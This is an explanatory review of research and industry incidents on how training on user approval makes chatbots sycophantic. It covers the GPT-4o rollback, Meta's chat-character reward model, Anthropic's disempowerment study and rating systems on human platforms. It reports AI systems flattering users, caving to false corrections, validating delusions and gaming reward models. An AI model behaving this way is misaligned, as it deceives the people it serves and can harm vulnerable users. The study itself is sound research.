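Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data by measuring how strongly each dataset activated an internal pattern linked to agreeing with users. Supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as much as preference examples did in two of the model families, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. However, the number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push the models somewhat toward agreement.

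People's ratings may also have influenced these models earlier than the table suggests. Advanced chatbots already trained on preferences wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning. A small model that imitates their answers can pick up a habit that those chatbots learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because the companies don't publish their training recipes.

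### Preferences that no person expressed

Human raters contributed little to the preference data for at least two of the three families. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for about half of the OLMo 3 pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. A GPT model judged nearly all the remaining OLMo 3 pairs and all the Tülu 3 pairs. Yang and colleagues' results for these families are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer trains on people's satisfaction.

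Preference training can increase sycophancy even when nobody has rewarded it. Blank and colleagues asked OLMo 3 factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. It changed its answer 12 percent of the time before preference training and 32 percent of the time afterwards. The large model that wrote many of the preferred answers was 22.5 times as likely to give in to such objections as the small model whose answers were rejected. When the researchers instead trained OLMo 3 to prefer the small model's answers to the large model's, it gave in only 0.6 percent of the time.

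Almost none of the preference data showed a user correcting a chatbot, and the few examples that did contained no sycophantic agreement. Training seems to have passed on a general difference between the two models through thousands of ordinary answers. Removing obviously flattering answers from a preference dataset may therefore do little good. Imitating the large model's answers alone had less than half the effect, so the comparison with the small model's answers mattered.

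The official Tülu 3 model became slightly less sycophantic during preference training. But when Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with answers from the large and small models, its sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can evidently make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the developer labels as better.

Blank and colleagues found a rise of 20 points for OLMo 3, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same stage. Differences between their tests probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented-sounding support such as citations, and OLMo 3 already gave in 60 percent of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues used a single objection, which left more room for an increase.

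### Suggestions and objections

Studies also disagree because they count different behaviours as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models and distinguished a suggestion that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from an objection after the model has answered.

For suggestions, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one before the suggestion (the gap), and how much of this lead the suggestion removed (the push):

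$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{the answer changes to the suggested one only if push} \ge \text{gap}$$

Suppose one model gives its own answer a 73 percent chance and the suggested answer 27 percent, a gap of about 1 in log-odds. Another gives them 95 and 5 percent, a gap of about 3. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 2 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, although it influences both equally. Later training made the tested models much more confident, so they changed their answers less often even when suggestions influenced them just as much. Pre-trained models already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. The main results came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but suggestions had similar effects on models with up to 72 billion.

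When the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Later versions of these models gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of, and between 6 and 52 percent of the ones they were most sure of. This tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier relative of OLMo 3.

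Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that suggestions and other misleading cues rarely swayed pre-trained models. Four of the five they tested gave in less than 4 percent as often as the finished versions. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' results for several of the same models, perhaps because the two teams used different prompts. Gupta and colleagues compared only pre-trained and finished models, so they can't separate the effect of training on preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning.

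### Changing only the reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training copies of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same prompts with different instructions for an AI judge. They picked 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy. For each value, one copy was rewarded for showing it and another for showing its opposite. Another AI system wrote the judge's instructions without any mention of sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

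After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the copies rewarded for the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. This growth is consistent with optimisation pressure amplifying a bias in the reward. When the researchers picked 20 other values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

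This is clearer evidence of causation than a comparison between training stages, because a new stage usually changes the prompts and answers as well as the reward. However, the judge was again an AI system, and the researchers had looked for values that would produce the effect.

A gap of 3 points is tiny beside the changes in the simulated therapy and booking conversations, but the conditions differed. The same process could have a small average effect in one case and a dangerous one in the other. Williams and colleagues made a harmful answer the surest way to get a good rating, then collected new ratings as the chatbot changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge rewarded agreement only as one part of a broader value, on prompts where agreement was often harmless. Human preference datasets tend to favour agreement only slightly, and often because the user is right.

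These experiments show that a reward for pleasing can change a model and make its answers worse. They don't show how large the effect is with ordinary users, because none of them trained one copy of a model on real users' thumbs-up ratings and another on the same conversations rated for correctness. They also give developers reason to doubt that dropping user ratings would be enough, because a model that imitates answers from an already sycophantic chatbot can become sycophantic before its developer has collected any ratings.

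## What happened in deployed AI systems

Only the companies that run chatbots have ratings from large numbers of real users and can use them to compare whole versions of a model, so their reports provide evidence that experiments with simulated users can't. But a company chooses which episodes to describe, usually changes several parts of a model at once, and mostly measures whether people liked the product or kept using it. Its records can show that it trained a model on ratings, or chose one because of them, and that the model users got then behaved differently, but rarely how much of the difference the ratings caused or whether users were worse off.

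### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

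The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

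Two changes can each pass a test alone and still fail when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a correction one point above a flattering answer, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The primary reward has 75 percent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, and each change lowers the primary reward's share by 10 percentage points. With one change, the correction still scores higher overall, by $0.65 \times 1 - 0.35 \times 1.5$, or about 0.13 points. With both, the flattering answer scores higher by the same amount.

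Under the training formula that Shapira and colleagues used, at an optimisation pressure of 5, either change alone would reduce how often a model flattered users from 30 percent of the time to 19 percent. Both changes together would raise it to 44 percent. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see only the reductions.

OpenAI hasn't published the updated model's weights or compared the full update with a copy trained without the thumbs ratings. Its explanation is credible because the company had the training records and was admitting a mistake, but it made the diagnosis within a week of the event. The update is good evidence that a model trained partly on users' ratings became more sycophantic, but we don't know how sycophantic it would have been without them.

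### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

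Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

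Users' preferences could therefore have favoured flattery both in training and in the choice between finished candidate models. Since few users see more than one version, a company also can't tell from an A/B test whether people return because the answers are useful or because the chatbot praises them.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. Either way, people who talked to the model at length noticed a problem that the average ratings did not show.

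The public reaction doesn't prove that most users disliked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and many of them were reacting to absurd examples. Someone who sees the same compliment given to a hundred bad business plans realises that it means nothing, but each A/B tester saw only their own conversations and may have enjoyed being complimented.

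Going back to an earlier version didn't remove the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. GG's flattery makes it harder to attribute all the sycophancy to the reward that OpenAI added in April. Thumbs ratings may have influenced GG as well, because OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. GG may also have become sycophantic for another reason, such as imitating the answers of earlier chatbots.

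Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that excessive agreement can have far more serious consequences than a poor answer to an everyday question. But they can't be used to measure the effect of the April update, because it was in full use for only a few days, some of the cases began before it, and the reporters were looking for people who had come to harm.

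OpenAI kept measuring how often users returned. Its spokesperson told the Times that the company paid attention to this because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable when someone returns with a new spreadsheet problem. But in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign that someone is doing well, though the study doesn't show that it caused harm, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

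In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it felt cold and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI then faced commercial pressure to make the chatbot more likeable again. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

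### Meta's chat characters

Meta's report on its chat characters describes a different failure, in which the model learned to score well with a reward model but did not win over actual users. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from Meta's internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time.

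Meta then compared the two versions on users for a week. Engagement breadth, the average share of the test period in which a user was active, rose by 0.05 percent. Engagement depth, the amount of activity per user who was active at all, fell by 2.9 percent. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2 percent in its own test.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot toward answers that the reward model could no longer score reliably. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Emojis alone probably don't explain the drop, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which users liked. But emojis can please users at first and become tiresome when every message has several, and the earlier conversations used to train a reward model wouldn't have included that reaction.

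Meta responded by treating a high score as a warning. It aimed for new versions to win about 60 percent of reward-model comparisons, set 65 percent as a limit, and watched for disagreement between the two reward models. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, with version 14 gaining 8.8 percent in breadth and 11.2 percent in depth. Three versions are weak evidence for that exact limit, especially as Meta also changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data.

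In a small study, the models that Meta had trained to predict users' reactions mostly agreed with the reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made them unsuitable as a direct reward:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer. The models therefore favoured long answers over questions.
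- **Ending bias.** Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where the chatbot was often thanking them or wishing them good night, so the models learned to favour such pleasantries.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could predict a reaction by recognising the activity, whatever the quality of the answer.
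- **Earlier turns.** The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

These biases can arise even if users don't enjoy flattery. A user who gives a thumbs-up after solving his problem may be rating the solution, but the system links his approval to its closing words, "have a good night". Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. The comparison is loose, since a polite goodbye isn't agreement with a false claim, but in both cases training can reward something the rater didn't mean to reward.

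The first bias is the clearest threat to helpfulness. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord without saying whether he wants to stay in the flat. A good adviser would ask him. If that question gets no reaction and a confident two-page letter gets a thumbs-up, training on those reactions teaches the chatbot to guess. Nie and colleagues do not report the size of any of the four biases, so it is impossible to tell which did the most damage.

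The paper cites version 12's failure as one reason not to use predicted reactions directly in reinforcement learning. But it doesn't say that version 12 was trained on those predictions, so the failure isn't evidence against thumbs-ups in particular.

Engagement was Meta's stated goal, so the recovery in engagement after version 12 is weak evidence that users were better off. Someone who talks to a character for an extra half-hour may have been comforted, entertained or kept from sleep. Some of the rise also came from a new feature that let characters make images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version.

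The report contains some measures that don't depend on anyone's enjoyment. Version 7, the last before the public launch, did worse on every standard test in the comparison than the Llama model Meta had started from.

| Test | Original Llama model | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
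| Basic programming (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% |

Meta wasn't training the model for mathematics, and retraining a model for one purpose often weakens it at others. Showing that the pursuit of engaging answers caused the decline in mathematics would require a copy trained on the same conversations for some other quality. The characters also got better at following their instructions, as their creators wanted. On Meta's internal tests, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. Nie and colleagues didn't measure how often the characters agreed with users who were wrong.

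### Approval ratings for Claude

Anthropic's records come closer to asking whether people approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, had an AI system classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a person's judgement:

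- **Reality distortion**, when Claude might lead someone to a false belief, for instance by confirming that neighbours are spying on him.
- **Value judgement distortion**, when someone lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion**, when someone hands over a personal decision or act, such as by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

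The researchers called these risks "disempowerment potential" because a conversation rarely reveals what a person truly values or does next. Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Reality distortion came most often from Claude sycophantically agreeing with what the user already believed, and seldom from facts it invented.

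The approval ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it can't be explained simply by people giving more generous ratings when they discuss relationships than when they ask for code.

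Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs-ups than average.

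This is some of the best evidence from real use that the timing of a rating matters. It also suggests that delaying the rating isn't always enough. A delay gives people time to regret a message and mark the advice down, but someone who still believes that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to do so.

However, the drop in approval is partly a result of the method. The researchers often identified harmful acts by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The method would mostly have missed users who acted on the same kind of advice and were content, or who never came back to the conversation. So the result doesn't show that people usually come to disapprove of such advice after following it.

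The higher approval for risky conversations should be interpreted with similar caution. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Users who click the buttons may also differ from those who don't. Some flagged conversations may have been harmless, for example when someone who hates writing got a message that said just what he meant. More than 95 percent of the classifier's labels were within one level of human labels on a four-level scale, so it could still have confused "mild" with "moderate".

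Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass on users' preferences. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger groups of answers. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and using it barely changed the share of risky ones.

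On these prompts, it neither amplified nor corrected the preference found in the raw thumbs-ups. A company can evidently build a reward that differs from its users' immediate approval. The result is only a rough guide to ordinary use, because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader sometimes graded answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic says that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Claude was learning from approval. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may click thumbs-down over broken code, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The researchers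 couldn't separate these explanations.

### Models built for public votes

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena, then called LMArena. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. When they ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

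This is unusually direct evidence that a developer adapted to its raters. The drop of 30 places also suggests that voters rewarded the changes, since both versions belonged to the same family. The drop doesn't show that the experimental version was less helpful, because people may have found its answers easier to follow, and the votes didn't separately measure whether answers were correct. The experimental version ranked lower when Arena adjusted for style, including length, so presentation accounted for at least part of its success.

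In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's rules made such tailoring easier. A few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the top score even if none of them is better. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Collecting more votes on the chosen version would reduce this gain from chance. But if voters do prefer some versions to others, more votes only make the one they like most more likely to win.

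Singh, Nan and colleagues also found that large companies received much more of the data from Arena's users than smaller developers did. In their experiment, adding Arena conversations to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test made of similar prompts. Some of that gain may reflect real improvement in answering the kinds of questions that Arena's users ask. But a company that trains on such data can rise in the ranking without its model getting better at anything else.

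### How companies say they use ratings now

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI kept using user feedback but promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against users' approval. However, sycophancy tests can miss behaviour they don't cover. Williams and colleagues found with simulated users that a chatbot can pass general tests and still flatter the few people who reward it.

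OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with advice that people come to regret, such as advice to send an angry message to a relative. It would help less when people never find out that the advice was bad. Claude's users, for example, continued to approve of conversations that had left them with false beliefs. OpenAI promised more choice between personalities as well, which may suit people who dislike flattery, but others could choose one that flatters them.

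OpenAI sets out its current aims in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It announced a new edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

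The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning from the new edition of the spec that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. The model should consider how a user might respond to information he lacks or to a chance to think again. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he would later want as a decision he has already made.

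That restriction matters because a chatbot that overrules people for their own good would take over their judgement as surely as one that agrees with everything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues similarly argue that people have to discover their own values and that a chatbot shouldn't supply them.

Mowshowitz sees the new edition as similar in philosophy to the old one. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This weakness matters for sycophancy, because deciding how firmly a chatbot should question a plausible plan to leave a secure job is much harder than agreeing that it shouldn't praise a soggy cereal café.

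A written aim is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI released the flattering update anyway. To judge whether the new edition has changed anything, outsiders would need to know how much users' approval now counts in training and in choosing between candidate models, and how the versions people use perform on sycophancy tests.

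Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its release process. Sharma, McCain and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training AI assistants, alongside artificial examples that developers generate from written principles. They recommend rewards that account for how people fare in the long term. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss a problem that builds up over many conversations. For example, a chatbot might give a reasonable answer each time a user asks whether his partner is manipulative, and the user might still come to consult it before every decision about the relationship.

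## Rating designs tried with teachers and platform workers

When nearly every freelancer has five stars, clients can't use the stars to find the best one. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested whether words would work better than numbers on the same freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional question to the private part of its feedback form. It randomly gave each client one of six versions of the question or none, and the analysis covers about 65,700 clients. The table shows the four main versions, each with six answers scored from 0 to 5.

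| Type of question | Top answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Comparison with other freelancers the client had hired | "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Adjectives | "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| Comparison with the client's expectations | "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

Clients who saw plain numbers picked the top one 80.6 percent of the time. On the verbal scales, no more than 35.8 percent picked the top answer. Each verbal scale had three favourable answers, so clients could praise a freelancer without using the highest one. Garg and Johari think clients don't feel dishonest giving mediocre work five stars, because five stars has come to include mediocre work, but feel more like they are lying when they call an ordinary freelancer the best they have ever hired.

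The verbal scores didn't rise during the 90 days, whereas the average on a new numeric scale that the site introduced in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months. But clients who gave many verbal ratings slowly became more generous, by roughly one point over 100 ratings. A short test of a new private question also can't show what would happen once freelancers' incomes depended on the answers. Private scores on this site began to rise as soon as it announced that profiles would show them, and freelancers could learn to ask for "Best possible freelancer!" just as they now ask for five stars.

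Scores that are more spread out aren't necessarily more accurate, since random clicking would spread them out too. In one version, the site shuffled the answers, and clients picked the first one listed 25 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 17 percent expected if order had no effect. Garg and Johari estimate that up to 10 to 13 percent of clients may not have read the answers. This adds noise to the ratings, but the effect is small compared with the difference between verbal and numeric rating scales.

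Better wording also doesn't remove the reward for pleasing. A client may still rate a freelancer as the best they have ever hired when that freelancer kept quiet about a flaw in the client's plan. In Baker's terms, a clearer scale may reduce risk but not distortion. It could even do harm, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula a less noisy measure justifies a larger bonus. An employer who overlooked the distortion would then tie more pay to a score that still rewards flattery, and this could do more damage, as it did when the tutor's reward grew in the earlier example.

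A longer scale could at least change whom a teacher tries to please. The blog post *Improving Student Evaluations* points out that when most students give the maximum of 5, a few unhappy ones determine a professor's average. In a class of 20, one student who switches from 5 to 1 lowers it by 0.2, so professors have an incentive to give in to everyone who complains. The post proposes adding a 6 for the best professor of the year and a 7 for the best ever. Two students who gave a 7 would then offset one who gave a 1. No trial supports the proposal, and the post predicts that students will overuse the new scores. A professor could also get 7s by being entertaining.

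### Hiding reviews until both sides have written

Hosts and guests on Airbnb review each other. Before 2014, according to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, the site published each review immediately, so whoever wrote second could return a compliment or retaliate. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, report an experiment in which Airbnb hid some users' reviews until both sides had submitted a review or two weeks had passed since checkout. People wrote more reviews, retaliated less and returned fewer compliments. Ratings fell, although the drop in five-star ratings was small.

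This design removes one reward for pleasing, because a host can no longer earn a kind review by writing one first. But a host can still charm guests during their stay, or agree with them in person to exchange five-star reviews.

It is also unclear whether guests ended up with better homes. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin writes that the researchers couldn't detect an effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. He also describes a second Airbnb experiment that offered people an incentive to write reviews. The extra reviews were more negative than ordinary ones but less closely related to quality, and guests were matched less well with homes. A fall in average ratings is therefore poor evidence that a new design has made ratings more honest.

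Results from eBay are more encouraging. Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who left negative feedback. Retaliation may have been a bigger problem there than on Airbnb.

### Counting buyers who leave no feedback

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. eBay's main score ignored buyers who left no rating, because it divided positive ratings by the total of positive and negative ones. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that more than 90 percent of the sellers they studied had scores of at least 98 percent, even though more sales ended in a dispute than in negative feedback.

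Nosko and Tadelis instead divided a seller's positive ratings by all of that seller's sales. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first gets 50 positive ratings, one negative rating and no rating on the other 49 sales. The second gets 80 positive ratings, three negative ratings and no rating on the other 17. The first seller scores higher on eBay's usual measure, which leaves out unrated sales (98 percent to 96), but the second scores higher when those sales are counted (80 percent to 50).

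To test the new measure, the researchers changed eBay's search ranking so that some buyers were more likely to see sellers who did well on it. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that these buyers were significantly more likely than a control group to buy on eBay again. This is stronger evidence than a wider spread of scores because it measures what buyers later did. *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a blog post, explains that a buyer who has a bad experience may leave the whole site, so other sellers can lose business because of one careless seller.

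A repeat purchase is still more direct evidence that the buyer was satisfied than that the product helped. Satisfaction and help usually match closely for a camera, since the buyer soon finds out whether it works, but they can differ widely for a course or a piece of advice.

Nosko and Tadelis kept their measure hidden from sellers, which made it hard to game. If eBay published it, sellers would have a reason to pester every silent buyer for a positive rating, and silence would soon be a much weaker sign of a bad experience. But secrecy is hard on people whose living depends on the score, as the freelancers Rahman studied found when their site hid its formula.

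### From five stars to thumbs

Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, studied a change in the opposite direction from Garg and Johari's. An online platform for hiring workers replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without advance notice. The study was about racial discrimination, not about pleasing customers.

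One platform gave workers with lower average ratings a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Under its five-star system, non-white workers earned an estimated 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned, according to the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. After the platform switched to thumbs up or thumbs down, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests that thumbs make customers decide whether the work was good or bad, which leaves biased customers less room to lower a rating slightly, as they could by taking off a star.

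Everyone on the platform switched at the same time, so something else could have changed too. But in online experiments, customers who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, which supports the researchers' explanation.

A two-point scale loses the detail that Garg and Johari were trying to recover. Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports the researchers' reply that 85 percent of customers gave five stars anyway. This reply is fair when the two-point scale is compared with stars, but weaker when it is compared with verbal scales, which did distinguish between freelancers. However, finer distinctions might also give biased customers more room to act on their bias.

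Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might slightly reduce the reward for pleasing customers, because a worker gains nothing extra by delighting someone who is already content. A driver, for example, would have less reason to offer free snacks. But workers would still want to avoid a thumbs-down, and customers could give one for an unwelcome correction.

### Adjusting teachers' ratings for grades

A university could try to cancel the reward for lenient grading by subtracting the part of each teacher's rating that comes from high grades. To do this, it would need to know how much grades raise ratings. Johnson (2021), in *Exploiting a Grading Policy Shift as an Instrument*, estimated the effect using suggested caps on average grades at Utah State University's business school, probably the same policy that Gorry studied. Johnson found that higher grades raised ratings. This makes an adjustment possible,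 but it doesn't show that adjusted ratings would identify better teachers.

Consider an example with invented numbers. The average grade in a department is 3.0, and each extra grade point raises a teacher's rating by 0.5. The department therefore uses

$$\text{adjusted rating} = \text{rating} - 0.5 \times (\text{average grade} - 3.0).$$

An ordinary teacher's students deserve an average grade of 3.0 and get it. A lenient teacher's students also deserve 3.0 but get 3.6. An effective teacher's students have learned more, so they deserve the 3.6 she gives them. Their grades raise her rating by 0.3, but the extra work she sets lowers it by 0.1.

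| Teacher | Grade deserved | Grade given | Raw rating | Adjusted for grades | Adjusted for leniency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lenient | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Effective | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The adjustment rightly cancels the lenient teacher's advantage, but it also drops the effective teacher from above the ordinary one to last place, even though 0.5 is the right figure for the effect of grades. Students in the example notice how much they have learned only through their grades, so when the department subtracts the effect of grades, it also removes the only sign of learning in the rating. Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto found something similar in their data, where ratings were unrelated to learning once they controlled for current grades.

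In the last column, the department subtracts points only for grades higher than students deserved, and the effective teacher ranks first. But the department can't know what grades students deserved without something like the Naval Academy's common exams, which most departments don't have.

Teachers could game both adjustments if students fill in the forms before they get their final grades. Suppose a teacher of ordinary students leads them to expect an average grade of 3.6 and then gives them 2.7. She gets the lenient teacher's rating of 4.3 plus a 0.15 bonus for strictness, which makes her adjusted rating 4.45.

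### Caps on average grades

A university can also limit how generously professors grade. In autumn 2004, Wellesley College ruled that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or B+. Professors could write to the administration to justify an exception. The college wanted grades to be more informative, but the cap also made it harder for professors to please students with high grades.

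Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared departments that had been above the policy's grade cap with departments that already complied, mostly in the sciences. Average grades in the first group fell by about 0.17 points relative to the second. A student's chance of getting a straight A fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29 percent before the policy.

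Professors' ratings in the affected departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by five percentage points from 61 percent, and the share who did not recommend the professor rose from about 5 to just over 7 percent. Students had to submit their evaluations to see their grades promptly, so the lower ratings weren't revenge for final grades they had already seen. As on Airbnb, people who couldn't yet see the other side's verdict could still reward or punish the one they expected.

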